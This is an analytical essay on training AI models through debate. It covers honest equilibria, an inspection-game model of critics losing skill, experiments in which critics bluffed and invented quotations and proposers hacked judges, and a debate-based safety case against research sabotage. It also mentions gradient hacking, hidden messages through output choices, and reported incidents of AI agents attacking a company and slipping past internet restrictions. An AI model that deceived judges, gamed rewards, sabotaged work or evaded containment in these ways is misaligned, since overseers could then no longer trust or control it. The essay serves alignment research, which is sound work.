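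Changing the debate question can help. Buhl and colleagues suggest debating whether a research paper is informative about the original question, as well as whether it contains untrue claims. A critic could then win by pointing out the liver damage. But Buhl and colleagues warn that these debates might still miss subtly misleading claims or poor framing. They suggest also debating the individual actions that went into the paper, which would reduce this risk only partly.

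Many tasks also have several correct answers, and a model could choose among them with a hidden aim. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) calls this the *exploitable search problem*. Suppose eight software designs would earn the same reward, but one has a security weakness that the judge can't recognise. A model that chooses at random picks the weak design one time in eight. A model that aims to introduce the weakness picks it every time and earns the same reward, so no measurement of slack or exploitability could distinguish the two models. A model could also use such choices to pass hidden messages, since a choice among eight designs can carry three bits.

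One of their examples is a model that gives sound advice about experiments but never mentions the problems its users have overlooked. A commenter on the post objected that this model is just underperforming, because mentioning the problems would earn more reward if the judge could recognise them. If the judge can recognise them, the developer can look for the missing reward with the exploration tests described earlier. Those tests won't help if the judge can't recognise the problems even after a good explanation.

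Pfau and Irving propose a second game that would make the model spread its choices:

1. The critic secretly picks a rule that labels some outputs as bad.
2. The proposer, who doesn't know the rule, gives its output.
3. If the rule doesn't label the output as bad, the proposer wins.
4. If it does, the critic wins only if it can produce another output that scores about as well and that the rule doesn't label as bad.

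A proposer that always chose the weak design would lose every time to a critic whose rule labelled that design as bad. The critic could use this rule without knowing that the design is weak, as long as it knew that the proposer favours it. With unlimited computing power and rewards of 0 or 1, the proposer chooses uniformly among all high-reward outputs in the only equilibrium. In the example, it would pick the weak design one time in eight. More generally, Pfau and Irving assume that every bad output has a good one near it with a similar reward, which ensures that at least half of the proposer's outputs are good.

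That is still a high rate of harm, and the commenter doubted that the approach could ever bring it close to zero. Someone on the authors' side replied that some uses might only need the weaker goal of preventing the model from pursuing the *same* hidden aim across many tasks. The commenter preferred a KL penalty towards a model that imitates how people would do the work, since this discourages choices a person would be unlikely to make. The respondent objected that this could limit the model to human-level skill and would require new human examples throughout training.

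Pfau and Irving say it is unclear whether their game would work with limited computing power, and they warn that a critic that shares the proposer's hidden aim might cooperate with it. They report no experiments, but the discussion of the post includes a proposal to train a model to write code with security flaws, then train it on the game and measure whether the rate of flaws returns to normal. This test would measure the harm directly instead of inferring it from the reward, though only for the kinds of flaw that researchers know how to plant and detect.

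## Whether honest play lasts as training continues

A proposer that answers correctly when training ends might have stopped doing so with more training. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both players become honest and the critic, which no longer encounters lies, loses its ability to expose them. If the proposer then happens to lie, it wins, and training reinforces lying until the critic relearns how to expose it.

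### An inspection game

The incentives behind this cycle resemble those between a ticket inspector and passengers. Inspection is wasted effort when everyone pays, but without it some passengers stop paying.

Suppose a critic always objects to the answer, but can first check it for a real flaw. Checking lowers the critic's reward by 0.02, perhaps because the developer penalises long outputs. The judge accepts a true answer half the time. It accepts a false answer 60% of the time if the critic hasn't checked it and 20% if the critic has. The table shows the proposer's reward followed by the critic's.

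| | Checks, then objects | Objects without checking |
|---|---|---|
| **True answer** | 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| **False answer** | 0.20 / 0.78 | 0.60 / 0.40 |

Let c = 0.02 be the cost of checking, and let g = 0.4 be what the critic earns by catching a lie, before that cost. If a share q of answers is false, checking brings in qg on average, so it pays only if

$$q > \frac{c}{g} = \frac{0.02}{0.4} = 5\%.$$

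The proposer earns 0.1 more by lying than by telling the truth if the critic doesn't check, and 0.3 less if it does. Lying therefore earns more only if the critic checks fewer than 25% of answers. In the only equilibrium, 5% of answers are false and the critic checks 25% of all answers.

The equilibrium rate of lying depends only on the critic's payoffs. If the developer increased the proposer's penalty for a caught lie but left the critic's reward unchanged, the critic would check less often and 5% of answers would still be false. To reduce lying, the developer has to make checking easier or reward the critic more for catching lies.

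Players that learn gradually may never settle at this equilibrium. If p is the share of answers the critic checks, the replicator dynamics are

$$\dot q = q(1-q)(0.1 - 0.4p), \qquad \dot p = p(1-p)(0.4q - 0.02).$$

Suppose 5% of answers are false at the start and the critic checks half of all answers. Lying falls to about 0.14%, or one answer in 700. The critic then has little to catch, so it gradually cuts its checking to 8% of answers. Lying then rises to 24% before the critic catches enough lies to reverse the trend. A developer who tested the proposer at the low point would find almost no false answers and have no warning of the later rise.

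The cycle occurs only if an unchecked lie earns more than the truth. In the original toy game, the truth earns more than a lie even when the critic never looks for flaws, so the proposer stays honest however much the critic forgets. A positive margin, as defined in the section on judge errors, therefore also protects honest play from the critic's forgetting.

### When the critic loses the skill

In the inspection game, the critic can start checking again as soon as it is worthwhile, but a critic that has lost the ability to find flaws can't. If it finds the flaw in a false answer with probability s, the share of false answers needed to make checking worthwhile rises to c/(sg). This share is 10% if the critic finds half of the flaws, and 50% if it finds a tenth. If it finds fewer than one flaw in twenty, checking isn't worthwhile even when every answer is false, so the critic has no incentive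 to relearn the skill.

The critic can also lose its skill at finding flaws even when checking carries no penalty, because it gets little practice. If one answer in 1,000 is false, about 60% of batches of 512 debates will contain no false answers. From those batches, the critic can only learn how to object to true answers, and the updates may overwrite its ability to find real flaws.

A pool of past opponents keeps some lying proposers in the game. The developer could also plant false answers. If 6% of the answers the critic sees are planted lies, checking earns it 0.06 × 0.4 = 0.024, which is more than it loses by checking. The critic then checks everything, and the proposer does best by never lying. But planted lies protect against the proposer's own lies only if the two are similar enough. Also, if the critic finds only half of the flaws, planted lies must make up more than 10% of the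 answers for it to keep checking.

### Early debate training

The first experiments in training language models to debate did not test whether a proposer stays honest. Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) described debaters trained by self-play and a judge trained on questions with known answers. Arnesen, Rein and Michael used a similar approach in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Their debaters answered questions about short stories, and the judge could see only the passages the debaters quoted. They trained the debaters with a variant of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies.

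The researchers measured a debater's skill by its win rate against versions from other points in training, and found that the judge became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael, debate was the only oversight method they tested that showed a significant positive effect of this kind. In earlier work, the judge had believed a single adviser about 90% of the time, so for this study they trained a judge whose stated confidence better matched its accuracy.

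But as Kenton and colleagues point out, both projects had debaters argue for a wrong answer half of the time. Because the debaters couldn't choose their answers, they couldn't learn to choose the true one. The experiments therefore give some evidence about how the judge fares as debaters improve, but none about whether a proposer would keep telling the truth.

### Accuracy that held in mathematics

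The best evidence on whether honest play lasts is the Gemini experiment by Kenton and colleagues, which Google DeepMind published in August 2026. The frozen judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model was grading a stronger one.

For each problem, the researchers picked one turn at random. The model played the debate once up to that turn and then produced several replies, and the debate continued from each reply to a verdict. Training updated the model only on the replies at the chosen turn. In a two-turn debate, about half of each batch therefore trained the proposer and half the critic.

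The critic's small gain in peak accuracy (74.7% against 72.6%) closed about 45% of the gap to the run with correct labels. That percentage is rough because the researchers trained with correct labels only once. If that run had peaked one percentage point higher or lower, the figure would be 37% or 57%.

After the peak, the proposer's accuracy held with a critic and fell without one, and the judge's verdicts followed much the same pattern. The researchers ran the baseline three times with different random seeds. They ran debate four times, with three different word limits and one different prompt, and saw similar dynamics each time.

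Transcripts show how the judge went wrong without a critic. In one problem, a secretary's boss puts nine letters on a pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top letter. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 arrives after lunch and that the secretary types it first, which gives 128 orders. But letter 9 could already have been typed before lunch, or could arrive after some of the remaining letters have been typed, so the correct answer is 704. The proposer's solution included passages in which an imaginary critic and judge approved the reasoning, and the real judge repeated the argument and accepted it.

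In a debate at about the same stage of training, the proposer minimised an expression by using a value that no choice of the variables can produce. The critic pointed out the mistake in a few sentences, and the judge confirmed it and rejected the answer. In another debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution contradicted itself, but the judge worked through the algebra and accepted the solution. The researchers chose these transcripts as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often the judge rejected false criticisms.

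Cross-play showed no clear sign of cycling. Proposers improved against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, and critics improved against a fixed proposer until about 25%. After those points, neither player improved consistently. Accuracy on the validation problems also levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then held for more than half of the run.

### Other explanations for the plateau

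Debate may have looked more stable partly because it trained more slowly. Its proposer had a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and trained on half of each batch, so it may have moved roughly an eighth as far per step. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how quickly a lone proposer would have learned to hack the judge at the lower rate.

Slow training probably isn't the whole explanation. A slowed-down baseline should have earned more and more reward as it learned to fool the judge, but in the debate runs the players had stopped making consistent progress. Still, a baseline with the same learning rate and number of proposer updates as the debate runs would distinguish between the two explanations.

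The runs also didn't test the forgetting cycle that Irving and colleagues described, which arises when false answers become rare. Even at peak accuracy, about one validation answer in four was wrong. These were probably mistakes and not strategic lies, but they gave the critic regular practice at finding real flaws. The result is encouraging about judge hacking, but a developer can learn little from it about a proposer that is right 99% of the time.

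Two simpler remedies failed in the same setting. When the researchers showed the judge two solutions and asked for the better one, the model learned to hack this comparison faster than it hacked the baseline. When they required solutions in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and fell faster, possibly because the format made it harder for the model to reason.

Debates that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic, and neither did the debates against frozen critics mentioned earlier. Wu et al. (2026) also found in *RLAC* that critics that keep training are more effective than fixed ones on factual writing and code tasks. Their method still verifies some of the output, though less than other methods do, and this checking may make it harder for a critic to gain by inventing flaws.

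### Weaker judges and an extra turn

Kenton and colleagues then made the judge weaker by turning off its reasoning and limiting its written verdict to under 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem alone. They compared three versions of the game: no critic, a critic, and a critic followed by a rebuttal from the proposer. The judge's verdicts stayed most accurate with the rebuttal and least accurate without a critic, and the proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the proposer was almost as accurate as in the ordinary two-turn debate with the stronger judge. In preliminary runs with that stronger judge, a rebuttal had made no difference.

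The weak judge's verdicts started out worse than the stronger judge's, but with a rebuttal their quality declined at about the same rate as the stronger judge's did in the two-turn debate. So the stronger judge was slowly getting worse too. The decline was too small to noticeably lower the proposer's accuracy over these runs, but it might have done so in a run several times as long.

Neither side argued honestly in these debates. Critics made up quotations, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and used bold text and capitals for emphasis. Proposers used capitals and made accusations of their own in their rebuttals. Even so, the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics when it read both sides.

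The experiments with misleading prompts had a similar result. A proposer told to give a wrong answer sometimes revealed this to the judge, with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". It later stopped following the instructions, probably because solving the problems was an easier way to win. With the weak judge, a critic told to mislead invented arithmetic errors. Training never corrected this because the judge often believed the critic, and the critic won reward as a result. Even so, the proposer's accuracy rose about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

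### Why bluffing is easier to learn than persuading

The critic described earlier, which earned reward for leading the judge to the correct verdict, improved only slowly. Its job was harder than that of a critic in an ordinary debate because it had to defend correct solutions as well as refute wrong ones. The scoring rule also makes honest criticism less effective. The judge rules on the final answer, and a solution with a flawed step can still end with the right number. So even after the critic exposes a flaw, the judge has to work out the correct answer, which a weak judge may be unable to do.

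A critic that can win by bluffing does not have this difficulty. Word limits of 50, 100 and 150, with a penalty that grew with the number of words over the limit, stopped critics from winning almost every debate through length alone. At the 150-word limit, critics were already more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

Kenton and colleagues think that with current models and protocols, debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless the developer restricts the players. The stability they found was therefore in a game they had adjusted by hand. A more persuasive critic might fool the judge in fewer than 150 words, and a subtle error might take more than that to explain.

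The limits applied only to what the judge could read. The critic could reason privately without limit, so checking a solution reduced its reward little or not at all. In the inspection game, this means c was close to zero, which is another reason the cycle was unlikely to appear in these runs. A developer who penalises hidden reasoning to save compute would raise c and make the cycle more likely.

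### Accurate proposers and spurious critics

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, on the harder questions of MATH, a public set of competition problems. One version of their debate had two turns, a proposal and a critique. A four-turn version added a rebuttal from the proposer and a final statement from the critic. The judge was either a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, or a copy of the Qwen model from before this training.

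With the weaker judge, proposers trained with either version of debate were more accurate than those trained without a critic, but less accurate than those trained on correct labels. With the stronger judge, the methods gave similar results because that judge could already recognise almost every correct solution.

The judge's verdicts became less accurate even as the proposer improved. In the four-turn debate with the weaker judge, the share of correct verdicts dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The same happened more slowly with the stronger judge. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, even correct ones. In the four-turn version, it often began by agreeing with the proposer and attacked only in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply.

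A proposer can improve even when the judge rejects most correct answers, because policy gradient compares each reply's reward with the average. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and half of the proposer's answers are correct. The average reward is 0.15, so a correct answer has an expected advantage of +0.05. If the critic gets so good that the judge rejects everything, this advantage disappears and the proposer gets no learning signal. The accuracy gains could therefore have stopped or reversed in a longer run.

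| | Gemini experiment | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **Problems** | Private set that the starting model found hard | Public set that the starting model could mostly solve |
| **Turns** | Two, or three with the proposer last | Two or four, with the critic last |
| **Limit on critiques** | 50 to 150 words, with unlimited private reasoning | 768 tokens, with the same limit on private reasoning |
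| **Debate runs in the main comparison** | Four | One random seed for each version |
| **Proposer's accuracy** | Rose, then stayed near its peak | Rose during training |
| **Judge's verdicts** | Stayed accurate for much longer than without a critic | Increasingly rejected correct answers |
| **Critic's late behaviour** | Pointed out real gaps and quibbled | Condemned every solution |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems and recognise correct solutions, which they suspect is why Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning. The Gemini model still had to learn to solve problems and criticise solutions. When most answers are correct, a critic can get little reward from finding real mistakes, so it has more incentive to learn to attack correct answers.

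Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their game. The critic earned reward only when the judge rejected the answer, so it had no reason to be honest, and it spoke last. These rules can't fully explain the difference, because both were also true of the critic in the two-turn Gemini debates. The length limits may matter more. A limit of 768 tokens allows several hundred words, enough for the kind of long critique that won almost every debate in the early Gemini runs. The two experiments differed in too many ways to tell which difference was decisive.

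Wells and colleagues suggest penalising the critic when the proposer shows that a critique is spurious. But if the same judge decides whether the proposer has shown this, the proposer gains a reason to call every critique spurious. They also suggest that both players make their final statements simultaneously, which would at least prevent the critic from saving its attack for the end.

### The same pattern in the toy game

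The original toy game predicts a truthful proposer and a spurious critic. If half of the answers are true at the start and the critic is always genuine, the judge is right 85% of the time. At the equilibrium, every answer is true and the critic always objects, so the judge is right only 60% of the time. The proposer's accuracy doubles while the judge's falls, much as in the Qwen experiment. A developer who saw only the judge's verdicts would conclude that training had failed.

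The critic in the toy game has to choose between genuine critiques and constant objections. A real critic reads the answer first, so it can point out a flaw when it finds one and bluff when it doesn't. If the toy critic did this, the judge would accept 60% of true answers and 20% of false ones. The proposer would then earn 0.4 more for a true answer than for a false one, compared with 0.1 more against a critic that always bluffs. The late critics in the Gemini experiment behaved roughly like this mixed critic. They were not honest, but they still found enough real mistakes that giving wrong answers reduced the proposer's reward.

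Once the proposer always tells the truth, a critic that can find real flaws earns the same as one that can't. Training no longer rewards the skill, so the critic may lose it. If it does, the proposer in the original toy game would still earn more by telling the truth. With the biased judge (a = 0.4), truth earns 0.2 more than falsehood while the critic can find flaws, but 0.1 less once it can't. A proposer could therefore stay accurate for a long time only because the critic still has a skill that training no longer maintains.

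A developer who plans to deploy only the proposer may not mind a dishonest critic. Kenton and colleagues mostly don't care what their critic does as long as the proposer's first answer is correct and aligned. This is reasonable if training has ended for good, but the critic's remaining skill also matters if the developer plans to resume training or use the critic as a monitor.

### Questions nobody can check

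Both experiments used mathematics, where answers are easy to check with an answer key. Kenton and colleagues name open-ended research and value judgements among the tasks where debate would be most useful. On those tasks, the developer would be unable to track accuracy to see when the judge started to fail. No training run has tested whether a proposer stays honest on such questions.

Later work doesn't appear to have filled this gap. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues discussed the training results of Arnesen, Wells, Kenton and their colleagues and still described judge exploitation as an open challenge.

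A developer can test for forgetting more directly than either experiment did. Cross-play between players only 5% of training apart would miss a critic that forgets slowly, because critics from nearby points in training would have forgotten nearly as much. The developer should instead save a fixed set of false answers, some from early in training and some from models instructed to mislead, and have critics from every stage of training respond to them. If the judge accepts these answers more often when the critic comes from later in training, the critic is losing its ability to expose them, even if the current proposer's accuracy hasn't changed. The developer would need about 560 such debates for each critic to detect a rise in acceptance from 20% to 25%.

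## Using an honest-equilibrium argument in a safety case

A developer with good measurements still has to turn them into a *safety case*. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan define this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case can also cover stages before release, such as training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

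Buhl and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched a safety case based on debate. They describe it as the first to use a theory of training as its central evidence, whereas earlier sketches used tests of the finished system. Many of its details are hypothetical and depend on research that hasn't been done yet.

### The system and the four claims

In the sketch, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman language model to help with its research. One copy, the *oracle*, discusses ideas with the staff and can't run code. Another copy, the *agent*, works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send the agent a technical question that would take people one or two weeks to answer. After about 12 hours, the agent returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. They don't ask the agent questions that involve value judgements.

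The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. The argument that it won't do so has four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate below a fixed limit.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

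The developer needs a similar argument for the oracle, because the oracle could manipulate or blackmail the staff. The developer also has to show that the two copies can't secretly work together.

The argument fails if any of its claims fails. The first claim has three parts, so there are six statements to defend. A developer who was 90% confident in each, given the ones before it, would be 53% confident in all six. Buhl and colleagues suggest adding independent arguments, such as tests that tempt the model to misbehave or studies of its internals. If a second argument also had a 53% chance of holding, and the two failed independently, there would be a 22% chance that both failed. But they wouldn't be independent if, say, the same flawed judge graded the tests.

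### Whether training reached the right equilibrium

The first part of claim 1 is that models of a realistic size can play an approximate equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues require the estimator to need at most polynomially more compute than the prover, and they call for a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since proved that a suitable estimator exists, under the conditions described earlier. But the requirement is loose. If the polynomial factor is the square of the question's length, the estimator could need a million times the prover's compute for a 1,000-bit question. It is also unclear whether a polynomial-time algorithm could construct the debaters.

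The second part is that training converged to a local equilibrium. The sketch's evidence for this is diminishing returns and reasonable-looking outputs. Cross-play or tests with newly trained opponents would provide stronger evidence.

The hardest part is to show that this local equilibrium is approximately global. Buhl and colleagues first note that an algorithm can solve a Stackelberg game written as a table in time linear in the size of the table. They call this weak evidence, because debate isn't such a game. It may be even weaker, because the table needs a row for every policy, and a player that gives fixed yes-or-no answers to 100 questions has 2<sup>100</sup> possible policies. Even a linear-time algorithm couldn't finish in any practical amount of time on a table that large.

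Even if training can reach a global equilibrium, it may stop somewhere else. Besides exploration hacking, the sketch considers two ways this could happen:

- Gradient descent may get stuck at an ordinary local optimum. Buhl and colleagues say they have no good evidence against this.
- The model may use its knowledge of the training process to steer its own updates, which researchers call *gradient hacking*. The sketch sets this aside by assuming that the system isn't extremely superhuman.

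The bluffing proposer with the four-step argument was stuck at an ordinary local optimum, so a developer who looked only for deliberate underperformance would miss it. An exploration guarantee would cover both deliberate and accidental failures, but nobody yet knows how to get a robust one.

### From equilibrium play to true answers

The developer can't check most of the agent's answers directly, so claim 2 compares debate with an ideal computation that would take far too much compute to run. It would list every possible argument and counterargument and have a simulated human judge evaluate every path through them. With ten subclaims per split and six levels, there are a million paths even if each claim is split in only one way, and a debate follows one of them.

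The claim therefore requires debate to give nearly the same answers as the full computation, and the full computation to be right. The theorem about prover-estimator debate supports the first requirement when its conditions hold, but no theorem supports the second.

The computation could miss some truths. An experienced researcher may be able to tell that a project will fail without having a step-by-step reason, and debate would have trouble using that kind of knowledge. This makes the agent less useful, and it could make it much less useful in research, where much depends on such judgement.

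A worse possibility is that a false claim passes every check. Suppose the prover argues that a program is safe because it passed the security test and any program that passes the security test is safe. In one subclaim "the security test" means a quick scan, and in the other it means a month-long audit. A judge who sees only one subclaim at a time will accept both. Cross-examination can expose such inconsistencies. Buhl and colleagues say prover-estimator debate doesn't expose them, and they hope later protocols will combine the two methods.

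They also leave the evidence for stability blank. They expected instability to make the system less useful without making it less safe, but the published theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### Why the sketch needs online training and low stakes

The agent may behave differently in deployment, either because its questions differ from those in training or because it behaved well only while it believed it was in training. The sketch addresses both problems through *online training*. The developer continues to hold debates about everything the agent does and regularly updates the model on the results, so that deployment rewards the same behaviour as training did.

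Online training corrects bad behaviour only after some of it has happened. It therefore works only if a few bad decisions can't do much damage, which is what Buhl and colleagues mean by a *low-stakes* setting. Let R be the largest loss from one decision, k the number of decisions between updates, T the total number of decisions, and w the agent's error rate after debate training. The sketch bounds the total loss, up to a constant factor, by

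$$R\,k\sqrt{T} + R\,w\,T.$$

The first term is the loss while the model adapts to new conditions. The second comes from errors that debate doesn't correct.

Suppose R is 1, the developer updates the model every 10 decisions, and w is 10%. If the constant is also 1, the bound after 10,000 decisions is 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000, compared with a maximum possible loss of 10,000. After a million decisions, it is 10,000 + 100,000 = 110,000. The first term, for loss from adapting, has fallen from 0.1 to 0.01 per decision, but the second, for loss from uncorrected errors, is still 0.1. The bound also depends heavily on the delay between updates. If the developer updates the model only every 100 decisions, the first term alone equals the maximum possible loss after 10,000 decisions, so the bound rules nothing out.

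If one decision could destroy everything the developer wants to protect, R would equal the total value of those things, and the bound would be useless no matter how often the model trained.

The bound also assumes that the model learns well from its new rewards. Standard proofs of bounds that grow with √T require convex losses, and a neural network's loss generally isn't convex in its weights, so claim 3 depends on the same unproven ability of gradient training as claim 1. Online training also gives the players more time to find the judge's errors. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge's verdicts were slowly getting worse even with a critic, so a long deployment might need periodic improvements to the judge as well as more training.

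### What a 10% error rate permits

With ε = 0.02, the theorem about prover-estimator debate allows the prover to be wrong on up to 10% of questions. If the same rate applied to an agent that takes 10,000 actions, up to 1,000 of them could be wrong. Buhl and colleagues assume the agent would coordinate these errors to do as much harm as possible.

The fourth claim therefore depends on Z, the number of bad actions that successful sabotage requires. Suppose Z is 100 and the agent takes its 10,000 actions in 20 runs of 500. If a 10% error rate is spread evenly, each run contains 50 bad actions, which is too few for sabotage. But the average would also be 10% if the agent took no bad actions in ten runs and 100 in each of the other ten. To rule out any run with 100 bad actions from the average alone, the developer would need fewer than 100 errors in total, which means an error rate below 1%. Otherwise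 the developer has to bound the error rate in each run separately.

Resetting the data centre is meant to stop bad actions from accumulating across runs, but the agent might interfere with the reset. Copies in different runs might also coordinate without communicating, because they come from the same model and may reach the same plan. If online training makes the agent more capable, it may find ways to do the same harm with fewer actions, which lowers Z.

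The sketch does not define what counts as one action. A run might contain 500 short commands or 20 whole experiments, so a 10% error rate could mean 50 bad commands or two bad experiments. Even two bad experiments may be enough to make a paper misleading.

The finished paper goes through a stricter check. The developer trains a copy of the model to assess the paper, holds n debates about whether it contains false claims, and uses the paper only if it passes all of them. Suppose each debate passes 10% of false papers. If the errors are independent, only one false paper in 1,000 will pass three debates. But suppose 5% of false papers exploit a belief all the judges share and pass every time, accounting for half of each debate's errors. Then about 5% of false papers will still pass three debates, and adding more debates can't bring the rate below 5%.

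Even 5% may be optimistic, because an agent that learned which false papers always pass could write only those. The check also rejects true papers. If each debate independently passes 90% of them, only 35% will pass all ten debates.

### The evidence for each claim

The sketch relied on prover-estimator debate before the protocol's designers had published it, and their first proof contained the error described earlier. A developer who had cited that version would have based a safety case on a faulty proof, and no test of the model would have revealed the error. A developer therefore needs independent mathematicians to check the proof, and must also confirm that the game used in training is the one the proof describes.

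The table shows how much of the argument is currently supported. "Proved" means that a theorem exists, not that its conditions hold for a particular model.

| Claim | Status | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. An efficient equilibrium exists** | Proved, with conditions | The corrected theorem about prover-estimator debate | Nobody knows how to compute the estimator efficiently |
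| **1. Training converged locally** | Partly measured | Accuracy and cross-play levelled off in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics debates | That was a simpler game, and Guan and Hou's small models failed to learn prover-estimator debate |
| **1. The local equilibrium is approximately global** | Assumed | Fast algorithms for games written out as tables | No exploration guarantee |
| **2. Debate matches the full computation** | Proved, with conditions | The same theorem | Nobody has shown that real research arguments are provable and stable |
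| **2. The full computation is right** | Assumed | Measurements of judges on questions with known answers | Questions that nobody can check |
| **3. The error rate stays bounded** | Assumed | Bounds for idealised learners | No test of online debate training in deployment |
| **4. The setting tolerates the errors** | Assumed | Threat modelling and attempts to break containment | No reliable estimate of Z |

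Better experiments could fill some of these gaps. A developer could train prover-estimator debate with a larger model, or measure how often real research arguments are stable. Other gaps, most clearly the missing exploration guarantee, need new methods. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques, and the corrected proof doesn't change that.

### Three objections and the replies

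A model that deliberately underperforms in training could defeat claim 1. Buhl and colleagues reply that an exploration guarantee would rule this out. They are optimistic about research on such guarantees but expect it to require new methods for looking inside the model.

Systematic errors by the judge threaten claim 2. Choosing AI research as the subject partly addresses this, because moral and emotional biases probably matter less there than in politics, though people still make mistakes in reasoning. The developer could also run trial debates, give the judges better tools, and let debaters block claims that people tend to get wrong. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case, and they don't know how small the errors must be. Based on the toy game, part of the answer may be that the judge's margin has to be positive on every kind of question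 the players can tell apart.

The sketch also replaces most human judgements with a model's imitation of them. That model might misrepresent those judgements on purpose, possibly to help the agent. Buhl and colleagues would test whether the model is capable of such deception, but acknowledge that the test may not work if the model is very capable.

The third objection is that the most dangerous systems won't be used in low-stakes settings, where claims 3 and 4 are easiest to defend. The reply is that an early system might still do valuable alignment research under tight restrictions, and that some of the same methods might later work at higher stakes. For example, the developer could hold debates about many candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out. The model could then learn from bad proposals before they caused harm, although a proposal that fooled the judge would still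 pass this check.

Buhl and colleagues also hope that people make fewer mistakes about severe problems, so that the errors left after training would be minor. This may hold for accidental errors, but it gives little protection against a model that chooses its errors for the harm they do, and claim 4 assumes such a model.

### What OpenAI has proposed since

OpenAI has since made safety cases part of its own process. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration because AI is harder to analyse than aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of the finished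 model.

In some of the guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to find and repair training tasks that reward cheating, and to adjust graders so that they penalise attempts to exploit a test. 卜, in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes further rules for reviewing the case. Someone from another team looks for flaws and writes a dissenting report, and each senior reviewer can veto the training run. These measures are meant to remove bad rewards and catch bad behaviour, but none of them amounts to an equilibrium argument, which would also have to show that training converged to honest behaviour.

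The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, praised the guidelines but doubted that even the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because it relies on listing risks. The debate sketch has a similar weakness, since it needs evidence that its list of failure modes is complete.

By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It said it couldn't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relied heavily on sandboxes and other security measures during training. But it had concluded from the July incident, in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, that sandboxing alone wasn't enough. In September, another agent used a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions to query a public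 chatbot. The offline data centre in the debate sketch would be more isolated, but a developer would have to test that isolation before relying on claim 4. OpenAI now has its strongest models try to break out of its training systems, which could provide some of the evidence.

A later OpenAI proposal would require developers to show adequate safeguards before their models cross each capability threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, the criteria for the first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor the models rather than on what training rewards.

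Of these efforts, the closest to the debate sketch is an outside assessment of OpenAI's models. As thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will spend four months at the company. One claim it will assess is that "Training did not incentivize subversion", where subversion means covert action against the developer's intentions. The team can check this by examining training data, saved models and records of changes to training. It doesn't have to show that training reached an equilibrium, so the claim should be easier to test than claim 1 of the debate sketch. But the claim would also establish less, because a model could still subvert its developers through a habit from pretraining that later training neither rewarded nor removed.
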